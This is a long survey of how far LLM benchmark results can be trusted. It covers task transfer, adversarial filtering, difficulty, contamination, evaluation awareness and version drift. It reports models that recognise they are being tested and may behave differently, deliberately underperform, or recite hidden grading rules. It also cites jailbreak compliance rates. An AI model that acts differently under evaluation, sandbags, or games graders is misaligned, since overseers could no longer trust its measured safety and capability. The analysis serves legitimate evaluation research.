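Bigger models tend to do better on most tasks, so Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how much agreement between tasks remains after allowing for size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average was 0.48, so models that do better than expected for their size on one task also tend to do so on others.

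Kearns then tried to predict scores on an unseen task. The procedure set one task aside, estimated five underlying capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to learn how it depends on those capabilities. The remaining 20%, from the models that did best on that task, served as the test. Kearns compared three predictors by their mean squared error on a transformed score scale:

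| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components, an existing method that compresses the other scores into a few numbers | 1.473 |
| Kearns's model, in which size influences the capabilities and each task has its own measurement error | 1.156 |

Kearns's model beat size alone on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that results on some tasks help to predict results on others. Its advantage over the existing method is much less certain. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between the two averages comes from a single task. The missing task was also "unseen" only in a narrow sense, because it came from the same collection and the procedure already used most models' scores on it, which wouldn't be available for a really new benchmark.

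A ranking of models may also carry over when their individual failures do not. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, trained a statistical model on the text of questions and on records of which language models had passed them. They used it to predict which models would pass a given question and which questions a given model would pass. They scored both kinds of prediction with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen fail, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

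Both predictions worked well on new questions from the same set. On a different set, the method could sometimes still predict which models would pass a question, but its scores for predicting which questions a model would pass were much closer to 0.5. These figures overstate typical performance, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile, which nine-tenths of the questions or models do not exceed. A safety team usually wants to predict which questions a model will pass, because it needs to know where that particular model will fail.

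Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested whether models have a general skill at handling unfamiliar data. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they tested the models on the original dataset and seven others. For each of the seven, they calculated how far accuracy was above or below the level predicted from accuracy on the original dataset. If there were a general skill, a model that scored above the prediction on one unfamiliar dataset should do so on others.

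Boglioni and colleagues found no such pattern. Scores on the same two datasets could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The largest OPT model, trained on a dataset called SNLI, scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. This is compatible with the rankings above, because the study compared stages of a single training run and removed the effect of overall performance. But it means that success on one new dataset is poor evidence of success on another. The experiment covered one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

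### Items chosen because a model fails them

When models start to pass nearly every item, benchmark developers look for harder items. An easy way to find them is to keep only those that an existing model gets wrong, but this can put that model at an unfair disadvantage.

Suppose models A, B and C each pass 800 of 1,000 items, and a developer keeps only the 200 that A fails. A now scores 0%. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B passes 160 of the 200 and still scores 80%. If C is closely related to A and shares half of its errors, C passes 100 and scores 50%. The selection makes three equally able models look very different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed that models with the same developer or base architecture tend to share errors.

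Actual filtering methods are less crude. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied one called AFLite, which they adapted to filter test items. It works as follows:

1. Choose a filter model, train it briefly on the task, and use it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training items, using only those numbers.
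3. Let the classifiers predict the answer to each test item, and record the share that get it right.
4. Remove every test item whose share reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 75% and 80 of 100 classifiers are right, the item goes.
5. Filter the training items in a similar way, and repeat from step 2 until a round removes few of them.

This filtering keeps the items whose answers are hard to predict from the filter model's internal representation. Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets using 18 different models, then tested separately trained versions of the same 18 models on the remaining items. On MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

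The ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Models fell several places when the filter was built on the same base model as they were, except for the weakest, which stayed last. A related method, in which people write questions until they find ones that fool a particular model, gave a similar result. On two rounds of a dataset written against RoBERTa-Large, that model scored markedly below chance, so its score reflects how people chose the questions more than its ability.

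Besides unfairness, close scores could explain the unstable rankings. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On two datasets of commonsense questions, where scores were further apart after filtering, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. Filtering also tended to keep items on which human annotators had disagreed, and some of these may be ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a filtered test's difficulty by how well the model used to filter it performs.

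Developers of safety tests sometimes select in the opposite direction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 3,350 harmful questions for *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese benchmark of medical ethics, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of five models refused, to make sure that a model ought to refuse them. This selection could favour models from the same five families, so they compared 15 models from those families with three from other families.

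On the benchmark's ten-point safety scale, the three outside models averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT families scored higher, at 8.81 and 8.75, Qwen scored about the same, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored lower. A test across models found no significant difference between the three outside models and the other 15 (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude models, after adjustment for the model and the question.

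They conclude that the high scores reflect real differences in safety. That is plausible, since a general advantage from the selection should have helped Gemini and DeepSeek too, but three outsiders are too few to rule out a moderate bias. Based on family averages, the 15 models are about 1.1 points ahead. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 for that difference, so the advantage could be almost zero or large.

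### How many of the items are hard

Even without any such selection, the mix of easy and hard items can change what a test shows. Consider three models whose success depends only on whether an item is easy or hard:

| Model | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Score if 90% of items are easy | Score if half are easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| B | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
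| C | 99% | 30% | 92.1% | 64.5% |

A leads B by only three points on the mostly easy test, so a reader might call them equal. On the test where half the items are hard, A leads by 15 points, although neither model has changed. C beats A on the first test but loses to it by 13 points on the second.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, generalise this example. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat a benchmark as a distribution over that scale. The user of the test has some other distribution in mind, such as the mix of problems that customers will bring. The two mixes can give different gaps between a pair of models, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how different:

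|gap on the test − gap on the intended mix| ≤ L × W

L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes as difficulty rises. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other.

Suppose easy items have a difficulty of 0.2 and hard ones 0.8, and the gap between A and B grows evenly from 0 to 30 points between those two difficulties. Then L is 30/0.6, or 50 points per unit of difficulty. Going from the mostly easy test to the even mix means replacing 40% of the items with ones that are 0.6 harder, so W is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The limit is 50 × 0.24 = 12 points, which equals the actual change in the gap, from 3 points to 15.

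If the gap between two models on the intended mix is larger than L × W, the test must rank them correctly. This holds for A and B, whose gap is 15 points against a limit of 12. The gap between A and C runs from −4 points on easy items to +30 on hard ones, which makes the limit 13.6 points. Their gap on the even mix is only 13 points, so the order could reverse, and in this case it does.

Sun and colleagues then estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the Rasch model. For most, they ran 12 models of widely varying strength, and for agent tasks they used published results. Since they had no particular use in mind, they compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulty. In ten of the 25, item difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to match that spread. The ten include MATH-500 (competition math problems), HumanEval (programming) and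 MedQA (medical exam questions).

An even spread is a debatable standard. Sun and colleagues prove that it is the most cautious choice for someone who doesn't know at which difficulties two models differ, but they don't claim that it suits every purpose. Whether a spread is even also depends on the scale, because items spread evenly in logits would not be spread evenly by the percentage of models that fail them. The ten benchmarks are therefore not necessarily bad. In practice, users should compare a benchmark's difficulty with that of their own tasks. That comparison assumes that each item is about equally hard for every model, which LiveCodeBench and the translated math problems have already put in doubt.

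Some benchmarks also have no items in part of the difficulty range. AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, has a gap covering 22% of the difficulty scale, and HumanEval has a gap of 16.5% despite its 164 problems. If a new version of a model improves only on problems within such a gap, its score may not change, and repeating the test won't reveal the improvement. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to fill these gaps. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks shortened the three largest gaps by about a third on average.

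### When nearly every model passes

A test is saturated when nearly all models pass nearly all its items. The items are then too easy to show where the models still differ. This had happened with three of the four safety datasets from HELM.

Success rates level off near 100%, as they did on METR's shortest tasks, so a small gap between high scores can reflect a large difference in ability. If two AI models score 99% and 98% on a test with equally difficult items, the Rasch model predicts that the stronger one will pass 67% of items that the weaker one passes half the time.

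The one-point difference is also hard to measure. On 500 independent items, the two models would fail about ten and five, and the weaker model would tie or win by chance about one time in eight. In the competition described above, the 20 teams had only eight different public scores, so many of them tied.

Errors in the answer key matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the test, and it will rank above the model that was always correct.

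A saturated test can still show that something has broken. If a new version of a model drops from 98% to 80%, the developer should find out why. But a score that stays at 98% is little evidence of whether the model has improved or deteriorated on harder cases. Filtering out the easy items doesn't always solve this, because it can push all models' scores down towards chance. This happened on MNLI, where the filtered scores are again too close together to rank the models reliably.

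### From a ranking to a level of risk

Safety decisions often depend on a model's absolute score, such as whether it complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A stable ranking is no evidence that a model meets such a threshold. Suppose three models comply with 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the harmful requests in an old test, and with 2%, 4% and 8% of those in a new one. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the models are below 1% only on the old test. Rankings also held steady while scores changed in both the rebuilt image tests and the reworded questions.

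Testing the level directly requires enough requests of the right kind. If a model complies with none of 300 independent harmful requests, its compliance rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% rate would comply with none of them only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That conclusion applies only to the population the 300 requests were drawn from. If 2% of real harmful requests are of a type missing from the test, and the model complies with half of those, its true rate is 1% even if it refuses everything else.

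The way developers select questions can raise or lower scores. A test made of requests that earlier models answered will usually overstate how often such models comply with harmful requests in general. JMedEthicBench could have the opposite effect, because it removed 1,415 candidate questions on the grounds that fewer than two of the five models refused them. Some of those questions may have been harmless, but others may have been harmful questions that most models answer. Leaving out the harmful ones would raise every model's safety score, though the ranking could stay the same.

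## Can a held-out test stop being held out for later models?

A held-out test consists of items that a model's developers kept out of its training and tuning. Whether a test is held out depends on how each model was trained, so a test that was held out for one model may not be for its successor. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2021 cannot have been trained on GSM8K, but if a later model's training data included a 2024 copy of the web, it may have contained the problems and their solutions. The later model can then score higher on the same test without being any better at arithmetic.

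### How a test gets into training

A test stops being held out most directly when developers collect its items from public websites along with other training text. Many developers therefore delete training text that shares long runs of words with a known benchmark, but this filter misses paraphrases and translations. Training data can also include discussion of the solutions, such as release notes that describe how programmers fixed a bug. Developers can also build training tasks that closely resemble a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own items enter training. After benchmaxxing, the items are still unseen, but a high score may be a poor guide to performance on tasks in any other style.

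Knowing that a model saw a test item doesn't tell us how much that raised its score. Singh (2026) measured this in *LeakScale* by controlling which answers a model saw. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing piece of code, and chose the correct value arbitrarily so that a model couldn't work it out. Singh then trained one copy of a model on the answers to half the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so that every task could be used to compare a copy that had seen the answer with one that had not.

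The copies without the answer scored about 25%, the rate for guessing. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. It still raised them by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or the programming interface around them.

These gains are modest, given that each answer appeared 64 times in training, and their size won't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, where a capable model can work out many answers for itself. The result on rewording matters more. If exposure also helps on paraphrases, a model can do equally well on original and reworded questions even though having seen the test raised both scores. This might be true of some of the models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues.

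### Newly written twins and newly dated problems

A safer comparison uses a twin test, a set of new items written to match the old ones. The best-known twin, GSM1k, comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had people write 2,108 problems in the style of GSM8K without help from a language model, then kept 1,205 after checking the answers and matching the sizes of the numbers.

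If the new test were harder than the original, every model would look contaminated, so the team checked whether the two were equally difficult. Annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two early models, trained on text from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets.

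Some models scored up to 8% lower on the twin than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families had this gap at almost every model size, and models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of 0.6). The leading models of the time showed little or no gap, either because their developers had filtered the data better or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If so, a twin test cannot be used to detect whether a strong model saw the original, but having seen it hardly distorts the model's score. Even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower on the twin, solved more than half of the new problems.

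A small gap in scores between the sets means little, because with about 1,200 problems in each set, chance alone can produce a three-point gap for a model that scores 80%.

More recent models have shown larger drops on programming tasks. MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of the comparison between the original and changed tasks, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek on the changed tasks. The paper attributes the drops to overfitting, which assumes that the changed tasks are no harder than the originals. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on people.

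Problems dated after a model's release avoid the work of writing a twin. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on mathematics competitions held in 2025. Many did better on the 2024 edition of AIME, the American competition, than on the 2025 edition, often by 10% to 20%, which suggests that they had seen the older problems. But each year has only 30 problems, and the 2024 ones may simply have been easier. A model that could not have seen either edition helps to separate the two explanations:

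exposure effect = (old − new) for the later model − (old − new) for the unexposed model

Suppose a later model scores 80% on the old problems and 65% on the new ones, while an unexposed model scores 40% and 35%. The later model drops 15 points and the unexposed model drops 5, so the estimated effect of exposure is 10 points. This assumes that a difference in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are this far apart. Newer models gained more than expected on hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The benchmark keeps adding new problems to limit exposure.

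### Models that recite the test

A model's own output sometimes shows that it was exposed to a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four open base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote more questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced one programming problem down to the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's scores with all leaked items marked wrong.

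| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items recited | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K items recited | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA items recited | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with recited items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last after the adjustment. Its recitations are strong evidence that it trained on these tests, but the lower score is not an estimate of its ability, because the adjustment assumes that it could not have solved any problem it can recite. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The remaining 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of problems it did not recite, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary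 science questions, it solved 97% of the problems it did not recite and 99% of the recited ones. Either ERNIE can solve most of these problems without having seen them, or it had also seen the ones it did not recite. The paper warns that finding no recited items doesn't prove that the training data contained no test items.

A match does not always prove that a model was exposed to the test. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has one sentence can construct the other.

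For models available only as finished assistants, researchers need other ways to check whether a model has seen a test before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test items that a reader could not infer from the rest, and asked three frontier models to supply them. The models succeeded substantially less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks.

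Another probe tests whether a model knows the grading rules. In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none. Textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice, so this example alone could be a good guess. But in a rerun of the benchmark, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules during ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor K3 did so on only one. An automatic judge produced these counts, so the difference between the models is more reliable than the exact figures. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), who first reported the problem, also edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule, which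 is much harder to explain as guessing.

### Two separate faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads the problem description and the code and writes a fix, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which press coverage has often failed to distinguish.

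One reason is faulty test cases, which would be a problem even if no model had ever seen the benchmark. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description leaves out. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave 59.4% as the faulty share of the whole benchmark, but 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500. If a model could not legitimately pass any of the 82, its score should be at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

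The other reason is exposure to the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. OpenAI does not report how many tasks this affected. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such hints. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no complete fixes, on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI now recommends. This makes it less likely that the procedure finds contamination regardless of the benchmark.

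The faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it. An equally skilled model that had never read about that version would probably fail. So as OpenAI's scores on the remaining problems rose, they depended more on what a model had read. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI first found the problem in its own models and published examples that others can check.

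### Models that recognise a test

New questions solve only part of the problem, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, could make test results a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions about every transcript, and the share of "test" answers was the transcript's score. The AUC summarised how well these scores separated tests from real use.

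The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. In all three closed families, the newest model did best. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's series runs from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6, so size may account for some of its rise. The test transcripts also contained more short questions and fewer coding sessions than the real ones, and models may have responded partly to that difference.

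Tests of awareness have the same transfer problem as other tests. An earlier study chose questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1, and those questions understated other models' awareness by up to 0.08, more than OpenAI's whole rise. Li and colleagues therefore selected questions separately for each model. They also found that all the judges rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models. A set of real transcripts with many from one company can therefore change which model appears most aware.

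In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes distinguished tests from real use better in larger models. This evidence is weaker than the title suggests because the researchers excluded the Qwen family, which did not fit the trend, and reported the best layer of each model, which gives models with more layers more chances of a high result.

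Awareness of being tested can also rise during the training of a single model. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's explicit remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Apollo found that OpenAI's o3 came to reason about how it was being assessed through reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities.

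### From recognising a test to behaving differently

A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice it without acting on it. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, provided that models answer honestly. Remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning give a lower limit. Apollo Research found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming, but models that do not reason in writing made them less than 1% of the time.

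A model's spontaneous remarks can also be wrong. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts at biology tasks in which Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where there was none. Yet K3 stated a hidden rule on only one Terminal-Bench task. A model can therefore refer to grading often while having little information about the particular test.

The best evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness directly. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), Hua and colleagues (2025) and Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity associated with being tested, then strengthened or suppressed them. Li and colleagues report that these interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, although altering internal activity may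 affect more than the model's belief about being tested. The experiments also don't measure how often an unaltered model behaves differently with real users than in tests.

Even a partial effect could mislead someone who compares two versions of a model. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, r₁ its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs, and r₀ its rate in the others. Then

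measured rate = (1 − *a*) × r₀ + *a* × r₁

Suppose r₀ is 5% and r₁ is zero. If *a* rises from 20% in the old version to 80% in the new one, the measured rate falls from 4% to 1%. The new version looks four times safer, although it behaves exactly as before whenever it does not suspect a test. The error can also go the other way. A model might behave worse in a test because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences, or it might deliberately underperform to hide an ability.

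### Private tests and fresh tests

Keeping test items private is the obvious defence against contamination. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing a closed model still meant sending the problems to its developer, so the researchers also held back a few problems from every model. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, has a public leaderboard, but its private test set makes its results harder to reproduce. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the tests, and similar faults in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years.

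Keeping test items private is less useful if the underlying material is public. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Its developers keep three of the 25 programs private, but the programs are open-source software. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the developers do not think memorisation dominates the results but cannot rule out that it contributes.

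Replacing the items regularly avoids some of these problems but makes old and new scores harder to compare. In July 2026, Scale Labs changed the test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas*, its benchmark for coding agents, because newer models had started to look up the published fixes during the test. It also raised the limit on newer models from 250 steps to 500. If a new model now scores five points more than an old one did in June, the cause could be the model, the tasks or the extra steps. Someone would have to run the old model on the new tasks with the new limit to find out, which becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the old model.

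A model can still recognise a test that is private or uses new items. Building tests from real conversations is more promising. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed removing the last reply from such a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original replies remained even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible, which for an unreleased model means conversations with its predecessors.

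## How much does behaviour change between model versions, and within one?

A benchmark score describes one snapshot of a model, but people often call models by names that can later point to a different snapshot. OpenAI's API, for example, accepts both `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. The dated name always points to the same snapshot, while OpenAI can redirect the undated one to a newer snapshot. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) scanned 200 open-source programs that call language models and found that 72 did not specify a fixed model version. In those programs, the model can change without anyone editing the code.

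A dated model name fixes the weights (the numbers that training produced), but the provider can still change the hardware or serving software, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. In a chat product, it can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Both serving problems and system prompt changes have affected users without a new model release. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic on bugs that misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

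### The prime-number dispute of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best-known result came from 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers concluded that the model had become worse.

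Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore get full marks by answering "prime" every time. The table shows what three simple rules would score on that test and on one that adds 500 composite (non-prime) numbers.

| Rule | 500 primes | 500 composites | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
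| Always answer "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "not prime" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

Narayanan and Kapoor tested both snapshots on their own set of 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that the two snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

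In October 2023, Chen and colleagues published a revised test with 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March snapshot to 51.1%. The two teams chose their composites differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a prime factor below 30, so that a model couldn't find the answer from the last digit. In the range that both teams used, 1,000 to 20,000, about two-thirds of all composites end in an even digit or a 5. The last rule in the table would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March snapshot. GPT-4 may have used this shortcut, but the matching score doesn't prove it.

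The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question. In one reply, the March snapshot listed the 33 odd primes up to 139 and declared 19,997 prime without showing any divisions. In another attempt at the same number, it went through the primes one by one.

Both teams agree that the June snapshot no longer wrote out its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do given a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers regularly fine-tune finished models, giving them a little extra training, and this can change a model's behaviour while leaving most of its capabilities intact. The June scores show a change in behaviour. To show a loss of capability, someone would have had to search for new prompts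 that restored the old performance and find none.

Whether capability or behaviour matters depends on the claim. If a test asks whether a model *can* help with something dangerous, a lower score on the old prompts may only mean that those prompts no longer work. A refusal test mainly measures behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the rate fell from 78% to 31%. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak and stayed near 100% with it. GPT-4's replies also became much shorter, often just an apology, but the researchers labelled all of them by hand, so the new wording did not distort the result.

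The study compared two separately dated snapshots of GPT-4, so Chishti and colleagues are wrong to present the model's changes as drift "without any version change". Someone using an undated model name might have experienced it that way, though.

### Gains and losses behind a single score

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined more recent versions in much greater detail. In July and August 2026, they gave 900 items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model name in their requests. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

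For each item and each pair of versions, they proceeded as follows:

1. Count the passes and apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the version made no difference. For 20 passes out of 50 against 35 out of 50, it is about 0.5%.
2. Correct for the number of items, since hundreds of tests will produce some low probabilities by luck. The correction, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%.
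3. Ignore differences of less than 20 percentage points.

Items that passed all these checks count as reliably better or reliably worse. As a control, Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure. In every comparison, the procedure flagged no items in at least 95% of the shuffles.

| Versions | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
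|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both reliable gains and reliable losses. On IFBench, the score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but 34 prompts became reliably easier for the model and 25 became reliably harder. In the Rasch model, higher ability makes every item easier, so a rise in ability alone cannot explain the losses. The relative difficulty of the items must also have changed, which is a form of DIF between versions.

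Some changes also reversed. On Omni-MATH, 23 problems changed reliably between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 24 between GPT-5.5 and Sol, but only 15 differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol. The last three of the nine comparisons reuse the answers from the first six, so the nine results are not independent.

The percentages will be lower on many other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu tried eleven and chose ones with many items that the models pass only some of the time. They excluded MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, because it had few such items. They also tested the three models one after another, so an unannounced change in OpenAI's serving software during those two weeks could account for some of the differences. Still, the main lesson for anyone deciding whether to switch to a new version is that a higher total does not mean it still does everything the old one did.

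### Wrong answers and wrong formats

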